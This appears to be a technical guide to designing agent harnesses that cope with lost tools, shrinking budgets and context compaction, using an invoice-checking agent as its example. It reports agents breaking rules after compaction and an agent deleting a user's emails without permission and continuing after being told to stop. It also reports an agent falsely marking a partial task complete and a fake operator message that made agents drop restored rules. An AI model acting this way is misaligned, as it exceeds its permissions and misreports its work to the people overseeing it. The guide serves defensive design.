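In the running example, the company hasn't authorised any lesser goal. Even the 5% instruction would not help, because 200 invoices are 16.7% of the total. The agent can still do anything that serves the original objective within its constraints. It can check 300 invoices against the emailed statements, ask employees for the missing ones and try the bank connection again later. Other responses need more care:

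| Possible response | Effect | What the rule requires |
|---|---|---|
| Deliver 1,000 results and keep 200 invoices open | The objective stays the same but is unfinished | No permission, provided the report says it is incomplete |
| Treat the 1,000 results as the finished task | Relaxes the objective | A question |
| Compare the 200 invoices with the company's ledger | Replaces bank records with weaker evidence | A question |
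| Buy copies of the missing statements | Could achieve the original objective but breaks the payment rule | Approval of the payment |
| Use an employee's bank login without permission | Gets around a decision about access | Not allowed |

The agent should ask before starting the ledger comparison, even though it changes nothing in the accounts, because it could use up tokens needed for the original goal. After the 300 checks, the agent will have one million tokens left, exactly enough for 200 full checks. If comparing an invoice with the ledger uses 2,000 tokens, all 200 comparisons would use 400,000, leaving 600,000, enough for only 120 full checks. If an employee found the missing statements the next morning, the agent could not fully check the other 80 invoices.

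The best answer also depends on the company's purpose. If the company wants to find money it paid by mistake, the ledger might show which suppliers were paid twice. If it is preparing for an audit, a clear list of the 200 gaps may be more useful. The agent can present these options in one question about the whole group.

### When nobody can answer

The rule's downside is greatest when nobody is available to answer. The agent can continue with work that any likely answer would require, such as the 300 checks against the statements. After that, it has to leave a million tokens unused, even though it could use them to produce something useful.

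Suppose the company paid four of the 200 invoices twice, at $400 each, and the ledger would reveal two of these mistakes. If the company can reclaim duplicate payments only until midnight and nobody answers before then, following the rule costs $800.

To avoid this loss, the company can decide in advance what the agent should do if nobody answers. This is safer than letting the agent treat silence as consent, because the agent could then get permission for almost anything by asking when nobody is available. For example, the company could write, "If nobody answers by 6 p.m., spend up to 400,000 tokens on a ledger comparison and mark the results as provisional." The company has then authorised the lesser goal itself and accepted that fewer tokens will remain for full checks. The instruction doesn't change the payment rule, so the agent still can't buy the missing statements.

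The invoice agent can wait safely, even when waiting is expensive. An aircraft can't stop in midair until someone answers, so its designers need to authorise a lesser goal for every fault they want it to survive. The rule offers little help when such a system has a fault that nobody foresaw. Following it could lose the aircraft, but letting the controller invent a new goal would mean trusting a choice that nobody had reviewed.

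## Replanning after a loss of compute, money or time

In the second version of the invoice example, a budget cut leaves the agent with 1 million tokens for 500 invoices. Every tool still works, so the agent can check any single invoice, but checking all of them at 5,000 tokens each would use 2.5 million.

This makes a budget cut easy to overlook. An agent that has lost a tool usually gets an error the next time it calls that tool, but after the budget cut, the next 200 checks succeed and the plan fails at the 201st. To notice this in advance, the agent has to add up what the remaining steps will use. It should keep the planning short, because every 100,000 tokens it uses to compare plans means 20 fewer full checks.

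A spending limit in dollars works the same way. Time is different because it passes whatever the agent does. An agent can wait overnight for an answer without using any tokens, but it can't wait that long if the work is due at midnight.

### What a damaged machine can do on limited energy

In 2002, Staroswiecki analysed which actuator failures a machine can survive when its energy is limited. The working actuators must be able to bring the machine to its target state, and they must be able to do so within the limit:

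Q(I_N, γ) ≤ σ(γ)

Here I_N is the set of working actuators, γ (gamma) is the state the machine starts from, Q is the least energy that can bring it from there to the target, and σ (sigma) is the limit. Some starting states need more energy than others, so Staroswiecki rates each set of actuators by its worst case. For the four actuators mentioned earlier, with a limit of 1.125 units, his results include:

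| Working actuators | Energy needed in the worst case | Within the limit? |
|---|---|---|
| a, b, c, d | 0.44 | Yes |
| a, c, d | 0.47 | Yes |
| a, b | 1.06 | Yes |
| b, c, d | 1.12 | Yes |
| a, c | 1.15 | No |
| c, d | 3.02 | No |

Losing a raises the energy needed in the worst case to about 2.6 times what it was, while losing b hardly changes it. The number of working parts is a poor guide to the energy needed, since a and b alone need less than b, c and d together. If the limit fell to 1.0, the machine could no longer survive the loss of a, even though its parts were unchanged.

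A budget cut can also limit how well an agent can replace a lost tool. If the invoice agent lost its bank connection, it could check 300 invoices against emailed statements with 2.5 million tokens, but only 200 of them with 1 million. A designer can estimate such limits from past token use and list in advance which substitute tools fit which budgets.

### Keeping a usable result at every moment

An anytime algorithm can give a usable answer whenever it has to stop, and it improves that answer for as long as it runs. *Budget-Aware Anytime Reasoning with LLM-Synthesized Preference Data* (Zhang, Ashrafi and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea to Dean and Boddy (1988) and Zilberstein (1996). Anytime algorithms suit an agent whose budget might shrink again, because a further cut only prevents later improvements to the answer.

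Whether a plan has this property depends on the order of the work. Suppose a full check uses 1,500 tokens to read an invoice and 3,500 to compare it with the bank records. If the agent reads all 500 invoices first, it uses 750,000 tokens and has enough left for 71 comparisons. If it finishes each invoice before starting the next, it completes 200 checks. If it also starts with the largest invoices, it will have covered as much money as it could whenever it stops.

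Zhang and colleagues tested whether the reasoning of language models improves steadily in this way. They recorded seven models reasoning about trip planning, competition mathematics and graduate-level science, cut the reasoning off at fixed lengths of up to 1,600 tokens, and had each model answer from the partial reasoning. Grok-3 improved roughly this way on trip planning, where its plans satisfied 74.7% of the requirements at the largest budget and 66.8% on average over all budgets. In mathematics, GPT-oss-120B answered 32.0% of the problems correctly at the largest budget, below its average of 43.9%, so at some point longer reasoning had made its answers worse.

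A proper anytime algorithm would have kept the better answer, but only if it could tell which answer was better. The Anytime Index, a summary score that Zhang and colleagues propose, uses the best result up to each budget, so it doesn't show this kind of decline. Showing the models examples of good and poor reasoning of equal length raised the overall index for all seven. When an agent can finish work piece by piece, it can protect that work more simply by saving each finished piece, such as an invoice check, in a file, where later reasoning can't spoil it.

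### Full checks or short checks

The invoice agent could also do less work on each invoice. Suppose a short check uses 2,000 tokens and finds 60% of mismatches, while a full check uses 5,000 tokens and finds 95%. With 1 million tokens, the agent can do 200 full checks or 500 short ones. Suppose also that the 200 largest invoices account for 90% of the money.

| Plan | Share of mismatched money found | Share of mismatches found, by number |
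|---|---|---|
| Full checks of the 200 largest invoices | 0.90 × 0.95 = 85.5% | 200/500 × 0.95 = 38% |
| Short checks of all 500 | 60% | 60% |

The calculation assumes that large and small invoices are equally likely to contain a mismatch, and that the amount at stake grows in proportion to the invoice. The agent can test this on the 700 invoices it has already checked. If small invoices are wrong four times as often as large ones, the large invoices hold 0.9 / (0.9 + 4 × 0.1) = 69% of the mismatched money. Full checks then find 66% of the mismatched money, still slightly more than short checks do, but only 14% of the mismatches by number.

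The better plan depends on why the company wants the check. If it wants its money back, the full checks are better. If it wants to know how often its payment process goes wrong, 500 short checks are more informative. Both plans relax the objective because neither reports every mismatch, so the company has to choose. It might also restore the budget.

The agent may be able to keep working while it waits for an answer. If a full check begins with the same steps as a short one, both plans include short checks of the 200 largest invoices, so the agent can start on these without wasting tokens, whichever answer it gets. They use 400,000 tokens. The remaining 600,000 are enough either to turn those 200 short checks into full ones, at 3,000 more tokens each, or to do short checks of the other 300 invoices.

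These figures leave no tokens for the final report. If the report needs 20,000 tokens, the agent has to skip four full checks or ten short ones.

### Forecasting what the rest of a task will use

Forecasting token use is easy for the invoice agent because its checks are alike. The first 700 used 5,000 tokens each, so ordinary code in the harness can multiply that figure by the number of checks left and raise an alarm as soon as a budget change leaves too few tokens. Forecasting is harder for an agent debugging a program because the number of steps left is unknown.

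Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *BAGEN*, tested whether models can forecast such needs. They let an agent work without a budget limit and recorded what each step used. They then replayed the run, paused it after every step, and asked the same model how much more it would need to finish within a stated budget. The model could give a range or declare that success was impossible. The tests covered GPT-5.2 Instant, Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen3-235B in four environments. The last column shows how often, in runs that succeeded, the range contained the true figure:

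| Environment | What the model had to forecast | Correct ranges, worst to best model |
|---|---|---|
| Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes | Tokens | 9–46% |
| Search-R1, questions that need several searches | Tokens | 0–37% |
| SWE-bench, real software bugs | Tokens | 7–44% |
| Warehouse, managing a firm's stock | Money, time and storage space | 17–50% |

Ranges that missed were more often too low than too high for every model in every environment. Models also warned late. In runs that would fail, they still considered success possible more than 70% of the time after using 60% of the budget, and this changed sharply only in the last fifth of the run.

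Even late warnings could save tokens. Lin and colleagues calculated that stopping each run the first time the model forecast that success was impossible would save 28 to 64% of the tokens in failed runs, depending on the model, and lower the success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points. These savings don't subtract the tokens used to make the forecasts. GPT-5.2 Instant would have saved the most, but it also wrongly declared success impossible at 6.6% of the pauses in successful runs, compared with 2.2% for Claude Opus 4.7. An agent could also respond to the warning by changing its plan or asking for more budget, but the study didn't test this.

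A model can be good at a task but bad at forecasting it. On the search questions, Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded most often, in 75.8% of runs, but only 23.1% of its ranges were correct. Claude Sonnet 4.6 succeeded in 71.1% of runs, and 36.5% of its ranges were correct.

Training on the box puzzles raised a small model's accuracy in predicting whether it would succeed from 25.5% to about 90%, but only 47% of its ranges were correct even after further training. Models trained on one task and tested on another kept 17 to 36% of their score. Designers should therefore compare forecasts with actual use on their own agent's tasks. If those tasks usually take 1.5 times the forecast, a task forecast to use 800,000 tokens would need about 1.2 million, which exceeds a budget of 1 million.

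### Telling the agent what it has left

An agent can't weigh its needs against its budget unless it knows the budget, so it seems obvious that the harness should supply the figure. Nabi, Ul Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Does Your Agent Need to Know Its Budget?*, tested this in an experiment with 5,835 runs, in which two small open models repaired short programs. Some agents had a token limit and a sentence stating it. Others had the same limit and a placebo, an unrelated sentence about belonging to a batch of evaluations. The main comparison gave these results:

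| Condition | Programs repaired | Average tokens per run |
|---|---|---|
| No stated limit | 73.5% | 10,088 |
| Limit, no added sentence | 53.5% | 630 |
| Limit, unrelated sentence | 60.7% | 602 |
| Limit, sentence stating it | 57.9% | 609 |

Results were 4.4 points better with the limit stated, but 7.2 points better with an unrelated sentence as a placebo, so the information about the budget added nothing. Running countdowns and other wordings also had no worthwhile effect.

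The stated limit reduced repairs by 20 points, but it reduced the tokens used per repaired program from 13,720 to 1,179. A quarter of the runs without a stated limit continued until they reached a hidden ceiling of 40,000 tokens.

This result may not apply to long tasks. The limit allowed roughly two attempts at a program, which left the agent almost nothing to plan. Knowing its limit is much more useful to an agent that can choose between 200 full checks and 500 short ones.

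### Finishing too early

Wrong estimates of the remaining budget can make an agent stop work it could have finished. Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, describes this problem in *Rebuilding Devin for Claude Sonnet 4.5* (2025). When Claude Sonnet 4.5 estimated that it was near the end of its context window, it took shortcuts or left tasks incomplete, even with plenty of room left. It consistently underestimated its remaining tokens and gave very precise but wrong figures. Reminders at the start of the prompt weren't enough, so Cognition repeated them at the end. The engineers also gave the model a window of 1 million tokens but let it use only 200,000, and the early finishes stopped.

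Anthropic saw the same behaviour in Sonnet 4.5. Compaction didn't stop it, so the company's engineers had the harness start a fresh agent with an empty context and a written handover. The behaviour was gone when they ran the same harness with the later Claude Opus 4.5, and Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* calls these resets "dead weight". Designers should retest such workarounds whenever they change models.

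The models in the study by Lin and colleagues tended to underestimate what they needed, which leads an agent to start work it can't finish. Sonnet 4.5 instead underestimated how many tokens it had left, an error that makes an agent abandon work it could have completed. This second error is easier to fix because the harness can count the remaining tokens exactly, but developers can still introduce mistakes in the count. Anthropic warns that if they lower the remaining budget themselves while resending the whole conversation, the countdown the model sees falls too fast and the model finishes early.

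An agent may finish early for reasons other than misjudging its budget. *Agent in a Bottle* (2026) tested whether agents could turn their abilities into cheap, reusable products. In 21 of 60 runs, the agent used up its 5 million tokens before declaring itself finished, but one agent submitted a partial file with 49 answers and marked the task complete with nearly 4.95 million tokens left. Whatever the reason, a harness could catch such a case by comparing the number of answers with the number requested before accepting the result.

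### Searching less as the budget falls

With a large budget, an agent can afford to explore several approaches, but with a small one it should concentrate on the best it has. Li, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Spend Less, Reason Better*, built this into a search method for agents that answer questions with tools. The agent's possible lines of enquiry form a tree. The model proposes steps and scores how much each one adds to what the agent already knows, because models tend to be overconfident when they judge overall quality. The harness then picks the next branch to extend, and the chance of picking branch i is proportional to:

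V_i^(1/r)

V_i is the branch's score, and r is the fraction of the budget that remains. If tokens and tool calls have separate limits, r is the smaller of the two fractions. With two branches scored 0.8 and 0.4, the choice changes as follows:

| Budget remaining | Chance of picking the better branch |
|---|---|
| 100% | 67% |
| 50% | 80% |
| 25% | 94% |
| 10% | 99.9% |

Li and colleagues report that on four sets of questions, this method did better with a small budget than the usual approach of running several independent attempts did with four times the resources. They also prove that with a large enough budget, the search will very probably reach an answer, though not necessarily a correct one.

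After a cut, the rule works only if the harness measures r against the original budget. The invoice agent has 1 million of its original 6 million tokens left, so r is 1/6 and a search would strongly favour the best branch. If the harness treated the million as a new budget, r would return to 1 and the agent would explore as widely as it did at the start. The method also doesn't count failed tool calls towards the call limit, so an agent could keep calling a broken tool until it ran low on tokens.

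### Working to a deadline

An agent can't work out how much time it has used from its token count alone, because time also passes while tools run. In *Timely Machine*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether models can keep to a time limit. They measured how long each model normally took on mathematics and science questions, then allowed it three quarters of that time and gave it a timer it could check.

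GPT-5.1 finished 33 to 48% of questions on time, depending on the set. On two of the three sets, it used the timer for only 8% of questions. But using the timer wasn't enough by itself, since DeepSeek-V3.2 always used it and still finished only 33% of the hardest mathematics questions on time, and 75% on an easier set. Training a small model to use its time well raised its on-time rate on the hardest set from 30% to 53%.

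When an agent has a deadline, the harness should show the model how much time remains rather than rely on it to request this. The harness should also save usable results before the deadline, in case the model overruns.

### Switching to a weaker model

When money runs short or the usual model is unavailable, a harness may switch the agent to a weaker model. Suppose the invoice agent has $10 left, and a check costs 5 cents with its usual model and 2 cents with a weaker one. It can do 200 checks with the usual model or 500 with the weaker one. If the weaker model finds 60% of mismatches, the figures are the same as for full and short checks.

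However, a shorter check affects only the checking, while using a weaker model also affects how the agent plans the remaining work, judges whether the budget is sufficient and writes the report. Lin and colleagues found that weaker models were generally more optimistic about finishing a task, although Gemini 3.1 Pro was also among the most optimistic. The agent may therefore become worse at noticing trouble when trouble is more likely. In the simulated chemical reactor described earlier, the weaker model never recovered from the stuck valve after its first proposal failed.

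A smaller model can be better when time is short, because it usually responds faster. Ma and colleagues compared six sizes of Qwen3 in text-based adventure games. When the game responded instantly, a model with 8 billion parameters beat versions with 14 and 32 billion in one game, because it could make more moves before time ran out. When each move took about 50 seconds, all the models made a similar number of moves, and the largest did best in every game. The three smallest models did worse than the larger ones at any speed.

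None of these experiments switched models mid-task, so the best way to handle the switch is a matter of judgment. If there is any warning, the stronger model should choose the plan before the switch and leave a fixed list of invoices with exact instructions for checking them. Ordinary code can take over the budget forecast. The harness can also test the weaker model on 50 invoices that have already been checked, including some with known mismatches. That would cost $1, a tenth of the remaining money, and would show whether the 60% figure is realistic before the company relies on it.

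## Recovering the goal after a loss of context

In the third version of the invoice example, the agent loses only the rule against unapproved payments, which has disappeared from its context. This kind of loss is the hardest to notice. A broken tool usually returns an error, and the harness can count the remaining tokens, but a context without the payment rule still reads as a complete set of instructions. Finding the gap requires a copy of the rule kept somewhere else.

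The harm depends on which part of the context the agent loses. An agent that loses or misremembers its objective may do good work on the wrong task. If it loses a constraint, it may break that constraint while completing the task. If it loses its record of completed work, it may repeat that work, which wastes tokens if the work was an invoice check and money if it was a payment.

### How compaction loses information

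Harnesses differ in the details, but compaction usually goes like this:

1. The harness counts the tokens in the context and starts compaction at a set threshold. According to Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, this is usually when the context window is 90 to 95% full.
2. The harness chooses what to keep word for word. It generally keeps the system message, which holds the developer's standing instructions, and sometimes the latest messages. A rule that the user typed at the start is in the oldest part, which goes into the summary. Some harnesses also delete old tool results, so the invoice agent could lose the bank records behind its earlier findings.
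3. A model writes the summary, often under a length limit, and has to guess what the agent will need. The number of the next invoice is obviously useful. A payment rule that hasn't come up in 700 invoices may not look useful at all. The model can also change a meaning, for example by turning "possibly a duplicate" into "duplicate".
4. The harness replaces the old messages with the summary. The agent's next steps now follow from the summary, including any mistakes in it.
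5. At the next compaction, a model summarises the summary. A rule missing from the first version can't come back unless someone restates it.

The last step makes small risks add up. Suppose the invoice agent's harness compacts the context every 250,000 tokens, or about every 50 invoices, so it does this 14 times in the first 700 invoices. If each compaction has a 95% chance of keeping the payment rule, the chance that the rule survives all 14 is 0.95^14, or 49%.

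### What agents do without the rule

*Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) tested whether agents break rules that compaction has removed. Each trial began with a rule, such as a ban on emailing anyone outside the company. The agent then did enough harmless work to fill its context and received a request that it could fulfil only by breaking the rule. Software checked the agent's tool call for a violation. The trials covered nine rules and seven models, with 27 runs per model in each condition.

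With the full context, no model broke the rule. After one compaction, the models broke it in 30% of runs. The rate was 59% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi-K2.5, 19% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and zero for GLM-5.1. When the models had never received the rule, the average rate was 47%.

The best evidence that the missing text caused the violations comes from a test with GLM-5.1. When Chen gave the model a summary without the rule, it broke the rule in 60% of runs. When Chen put the rule back into the same summary, the model never broke it. The model also followed the rule in a long, uncompacted context, so length alone wasn't the cause.

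A further test used one model to write the summary and another to act on it. The table gives the share of runs in which the agent broke the rule, with 15 runs in each cell:

| Summary written by | DeepSeek acting | GLM acting | Claude acting |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 93% | 53% | 33% |
| GLM | 13% | 7% | 7% |
| Claude | 60% | 53% | 47% |

GLM's good record therefore came mostly from its summaries, which kept the rule. The agent also had some effect. When both worked from DeepSeek's summaries, Claude broke the rule about a third as often as DeepSeek did, so Chen goes a little too far in concluding that the summariser causes the failure and the agent doesn't.

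The kind of rule mattered even more. Violations rose by 50 percentage points for company rules, such as a spending limit or a ban on certain email addresses, but by only 6 points for general safety norms, such as not disclosing a customer's social security number. Models learn the general norms in training and can follow them without a reminder. Training doesn't cover a particular company's requirement to approve every payment, so compaction puts rules like this at the most risk.

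Chen deliberately made the summaries very short, so these rates don't predict what would happen in ordinary use. With a 300-word limit, 88% of the rules survived and agents broke 7% of them, while with a 15-word limit, 23% survived and agents broke 28%. But the problem also appeared with a summariser from LangMem, a published software library. In that test, DeepSeek broke the rule in 19 of 20 runs and GLM in 14 of 20. Repeated compaction also increased violations, which reached 78% after four rounds.

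### Why good benchmark scores can hide the loss

Salle and colleagues studied much longer tasks, including reproducing research papers and rebuilding a program without access to its source code. They varied how often compaction happened by setting its threshold between 160,000 and 380,000 tokens. The scores of Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 hardly changed. The threshold had more effect on the older GPT-5.3-Codex when it reproduced research papers. It scored 0.38 at the lowest threshold and about 0.60 at thresholds of 260,000 tokens or more.

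The summaries still lost rules. In the program-rebuilding task, the user's first message banned copying the original program, using the internet and submitting work that wasn't original. On average, 0.92 of these three rules were missing from the first summary, 1.93 from the tenth and 2.65 from the thirtieth. The later averages cover only runs that compacted that often, so a changing mix of models may explain part of the rise. The prompt for writing summaries asked for constraints that should persist, so a general instruction to keep them isn't enough.

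The cheating that Salle and colleagues observed began before the first compaction, so the loss of rules didn't cause it. Their experiment shows that rules disappear, and *Governance Decay* provides the evidence that agents then break them.

The study also covered 44 real sessions in which people worked with a coding agent. A language model extracted 269 constraints that users had stated before a compaction, and another judged whether each was in the next summary. Summaries lost 6.2% of the requirements for what to build, but 35.9% of the instructions about how to work and 36.8% of those about what to leave alone. Overall, 19% of the constraints were lost, or 24.5% according to a second judge. The study didn't track what happened after the constraints were lost.

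The difference arises because an agent's files can show what it was building but not the limits the user set. If a summary omits that a program should have a search function, the agent may find a half-written one in its files. The files won't show that the user wanted to approve each change or that one folder was off limits. Similarly, the invoice agent's results file shows which invoices it has checked but not that it needs approval to pay them.

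### Losing track of finished work

*CompAct-Bench* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured mainly the loss of evidence and progress. The researchers took 200 tasks that an agent had solved three times out of three, stopped a successful run partway through, and had a model shorten the history to about a tenth of its length. The agent then continued from that summary and the original request.

With twelve models writing the summaries, agents finished 56.7% of the tasks on average. They finished 68.5% with summaries from the best summariser, Claude Opus 5. Some of the failures may be due to the strict limit on actions, which allowed only as many further steps as the successful run had needed. An agent that took a slightly longer route would fail even with a perfect summary.

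Later compaction hurt agents that searched the web but helped those that wrote software:

| Compaction after | Search tasks finished | Coding tasks finished |
|---|---|---|
| 25% of the run | 52.9% | 64.0% |
| 50% of the run | 42.6% | 72.7% |
| 75% of the run | 34.6% | 86.1% |

A search agent's findings exist mainly in its context, so it loses more of them if the context is lost later in the task. But a coding agent's progress is in its files. With no history or summary, coding agents finished 71.9% of tasks when they started from the files as they stood at the 75% point, but only 15.6% when they started from the original files.

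Among the failed runs, agents repeated completed work 18.2 percentage points more often when the summary omitted something critical. When the summary presented a guess as an established fact, agents sometimes stopped too early with a wrong answer.

*T1* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) describes a training campaign at Tencent in which 98.3% of attempts to write a full summary failed because the harness requested summaries too long for the available space. The harness kept only a short fragment of the history. Agents repeated finished work, the average run grew from 22 turns to 30, and more runs hit their time limit. This was an accident in one campaign, without a controlled comparison, but it shows that a harness can keep running and producing results after its agents have lost most of their history. A rise in steps per invoice could be an early sign of this, although harder invoices would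 have the same effect.

### Why the studies seem to disagree

Compaction hardly changed the scores of two models in one study and prevented agents from finishing over 40% of tasks in another. The studies gave agents different things to fall back on and measured different kinds of harm:

| Study | What the agent had after compaction | Measure of harm | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salle and colleagues | A summary and its own files | Quality of the finished work | Little change for two newer models |
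| CompAct-Bench | A very short summary, the original request and any saved files | Finishing within a strict limit on actions | 56.7% of tasks finished |
| Chen | A short summary and a new request | Breaking an earlier rule | 30% of runs, compared with none before compaction |

Agents can recover lost progress if it is recorded in their files and they have time to read them. They are much less likely to recover a rule that existed only in the conversation, and a score for the finished work won't show that the rule is gone. Good benchmark results therefore don't establish that compaction is safe for an agent with access to payments.

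### The deleted emails

In February 2026, Summer Yue, who works on AI safety at Meta, reported that OpenClaw, an open-source agent running on her computer, had deleted emails from her inbox without permission. According to her posts, which Willison (2026) reproduces, she had asked it to suggest which emails to archive or delete and to do nothing until she told it to. The inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, and the agent, she wrote, "lost my original instruction". She told it several times from her phone to stop, then ran to the computer to shut it down.

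The news reports rest on Yue's posts and screenshots, and her explanation that the agent lost her first instruction is plausible but not proven. In Hindustan Times' *Meta AI safety researcher recalls moment OpenClaw agent deleted her emails*, the agent's reply afterwards begins, "Yes, I remember. And I violated it." This seems to contradict her explanation, but Yue had just restated the instruction in her question, so the agent could have replied this way without any record of the original. Yue also had some doubt about the cause. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reports that she had deleted the standing instructions to "be proactive" that she could find, but told another user she might have missed one. The loss of the first instruction also doesn't explain why the agent carried on after she told it to stop.

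Whatever the cause, the case shows a weakness in how people test agents. Goldman (2026) reports in *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great* that the same setup had worked for weeks on a small test inbox. By Yue's account, the small inbox never triggered compaction, so the testing couldn't reveal the problem. A useful test has to run long enough for several compactions and then give the agent a chance to break the rule.

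The agent said it had now written the rule into its memory file. Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director* notes that such a file survives compaction, while an instruction in the chat may not. But the file protects a rule only if the harness reloads the file after compaction. In Chen's experiments, compaction damaged rules that reached the agent as memory entries in the conversation nearly as much as rules in the user's messages. It did no damage to rules in the system message, which the harness preserved.

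### Checking a summary before using it

A harness could check each summary before the agent relies on it, but the check depends on which information the agent will need. Slipstream, a system built by Chen and colleagues at Princeton, collects evidence of this by letting the agent continue with its full context while a model writes the summary. The agent usually completes two to four steps in that time. By default, the agent's own model, given a separate prompt, then checks whether the summary contains the facts those steps used and supports the same plan. If the summary fails this check, the harness repairs it before using it.

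In one case from the study, an agent had to remove calls to a function from one file and keep them in another. The summary changed this to an instruction to remove the function everywhere, and the agent broke the program. With Slipstream, the agent would have taken its next step using the full context, leaving the second file alone and starting to test. The judge could have compared that step with the summary.

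In tests with two fairly small models, Slipstream raised success by 2.6 to 8.8 percentage points on software tasks and by 1.3 to 4.6 points on web searches. Letting the agent continue without the judge brought almost no improvement, so the gain came from the judge's check.

The check covers only what comes up in the next few steps. This was enough for most of the errors in the study, since 88% of the errors in software tasks showed their first effect within three steps. But suppose the invoice agent's next three steps are to open an invoice, look up a payment and compare the amounts. None of these steps involves the payment rule, so the judge could approve a summary that omits it. The rule would matter only when the agent came across an unpaid invoice, perhaps hours later. A harness therefore also needs to compare each summary with a saved list of rules, whether or not the agent has used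 them recently.

### A recovery procedure

The harness should start the recovery, because it knows when compaction has happened and the agent may not. The procedure has two steps of preparation and four that follow every compaction:

1. Before the work starts, the harness saves the objective and the constraints word for word in a record that the agent can't edit. It adds any later instructions from the user, with the time and the sender.
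2. During the work, the agent saves each finished result in a file. The harness logs every action that changes something, including the idempotency key for each payment.
3. When compaction begins, the harness blocks irreversible actions such as payments, deletions and outgoing emails. The agent can still read.
4. The harness puts the saved objective and constraints back into the context. If a rule comes from a document that may have changed, such as a spending policy, the harness reads the document again.
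5. The agent compares the summary with its results file, the log and the real state of any accounts or files it has changed.
6. The harness lifts the block once steps 4 and 5 are complete. If the original instructions are missing, the block stays until someone with authority restates them.

Step 4 has the most direct support. Chen tested a version of it, called Constraint Pinning, which reduced violations after compaction from 30% to zero across all seven models. The rules took up only about 47 tokens. Agents still completed 99% of similar actions that the rules allowed, so the reminder didn't make them overcautious.

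Saving the whole conversation and telling the agent where to find it is a weaker substitute. When Salle and colleagues tried this, scores didn't improve, and GPT-5.3-Codex's score on the research papers fell from 0.38 to about 0.24. They didn't measure whether it kept rules from being lost, but an agent that doesn't know a rule is missing has little reason to look for it.

Restoring the text recovers only rules that someone put into words, so an unspoken expectation can still disappear. An attacker can also pretend to cancel a rule. When Chen inserted a fake message from the operator, agents broke 17% of the restored rules. They still broke 10% when warned that only the operator could change the rules. Changes to the saved record should therefore come through a separate channel, such as a settings page that requires a login.

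An agent can also break a rule that is still in its context, which is another reason for ordinary code to refuse any payment without a recorded approval. If the record of an approval is lost, the agent only has to ask for it again, whereas an agent that loses a prohibition written only in its context may spend the company's money without permission.

### Restoring the payment rule

After the invoice agent finishes invoice 700, its harness compacts the context for the fourteenth time. The new summary includes the request to check the invoices but omits the payment rule. Invoice 701 is for $2,400, is overdue, and has no matching payment in the bank records. If the summary had included the rule, the agent would report the invoice as a mismatch. Instead, it might pay the supplier, which would also clear the mismatch.

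The harness has already blocked payments, so the agent can't make any. It compares the summary with the saved instructions, finds that the rule is missing and puts it back. It then checks its progress. If the summary lists 680 finished invoices but the results file contains 700, the agent confirms that the 20 extra entries are complete and then goes by the file. Repeating those 20 checks would use 100,000 tokens and leave too few for the last 20 invoices in the task.

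Suppose the company had also approved one payment of $400 earlier, and the summary mentions the approval but not whether the agent used it. The agent looks at the log and the bank account before doing anything:

- If the payment is in the account, the approval has been used and the agent doesn't pay again.
- If the log contains a payment request but the account shows no payment, the request may still be on its way. The agent can safely resend it only with the same idempotency key.
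- If the complete log contains no request, the agent hasn't paid yet and the approval still stands.

The harness should also check how long the rule has been missing. If it kept the earlier summaries, it can search them for the first one without the rule. Suppose that is the tenth summary, which a model wrote after invoice 500. The agent then worked through 200 invoices without the rule, so the harness has to compare every payment in that period with the company's approvals. Restoring the rule can't undo a payment, so if the harness finds one that nobody approved, it should keep payments blocked and tell the company immediately.

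## Stopping, handing over and reporting what was not done

After checking 300 of its last 500 invoices against emailed statements, the invoice agent has a million tokens left and 200 invoices it can't check. It could keep looking for bank records, or it could stop. An agent should stop when any of these is true:

- No permitted action would bring it closer to the objective, or to a lesser one that someone has authorised.
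- The only ways left to continue would relax the objective or a constraint, and the agent has no authority to do that.
- Further attempts would probably cost more than they return.

Software can help decide which actions an agent is permitted to take. *Safe, Persistent, and Evolving Agent Harness for Understanding Partially Observable Worlds* (Gao, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes a harness for office work that checks every proposed action against the organisation's policies before running it, then allows the action, blocks it or requests more evidence. If the harness blocks everything the agent can think of, the agent has a good reason to stop. The paper's scoring also counts a run as successful when the agent correctly finds that it can't complete the task safely.

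The cost of further attempts is partly a matter of arithmetic. Suppose that searching the company's shared folders for the missing statements would use 50,000 tokens, as much as ten full checks, and that there is a 50% chance an employee will supply the statements tomorrow anyway. If the agent waits, it can expect to check 0.5 × 200 = 100 more invoices. If it searches, it can afford only 190 checks afterwards. With a chance p that the search succeeds, the expected number is:

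190p + 0.5 × 190 × (1 − p) = 95 + 95p

A search for the statements is worthwhile only if its chance of success is above about 5%. The agent should therefore try a search with a 10% chance, but stop if that fails and the next has only a 2% chance. If the employee were 90% likely to have the statements, even the first search would need about a 47% chance of success to be worthwhile. The more likely it is that someone else can solve the problem, the sooner the agent should stop and ask.

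The agent also has to stop while it can still afford to write its report.

### Agents that carry on when they know enough to stop

Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Stop*, tested whether coding agents stop at the right time. They took 102 solvable repair tasks from ten Python projects and introduced twelve kinds of obstacle, which called for different responses:

| Obstacle | Right response |
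|---|---|
| A lasting barrier, such as source code the agent may not change | Try the permitted ways to recover, then ask for help |
| Tests that can't run, although the agent can still edit the code | Keep useful edits and report that they are untested |
| A temporary fault | Retry and continue |
| A reported bug that doesn't exist | Check, then report the mismatch |

For each lasting barrier, the researchers defined what an agent had to see before it could know that it needed help. If a software package was missing, for example, the agent had to see the error and then try and fail to install the package. Software then found the step at which each run reached this point.

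Eight models attempted the tasks, in 19,371 runs of up to 80 steps. Each model worked with and without a handover tool, which ended the run and sent a structured request for help. Even without the tool, agents could end a run honestly by marking their work as unverified. The results for lasting barriers were:

| | Without the handover tool | With it |
|---|---|---|
| Runs that found enough evidence | 98.6% | 99.1% |
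| Average tool calls after that point | 38.9 | 17.5 |
| Runs that continued to the limit | 34.0% | 6.7% |
| Runs with an unsafe request after that point | 3.89% | 0.68% |

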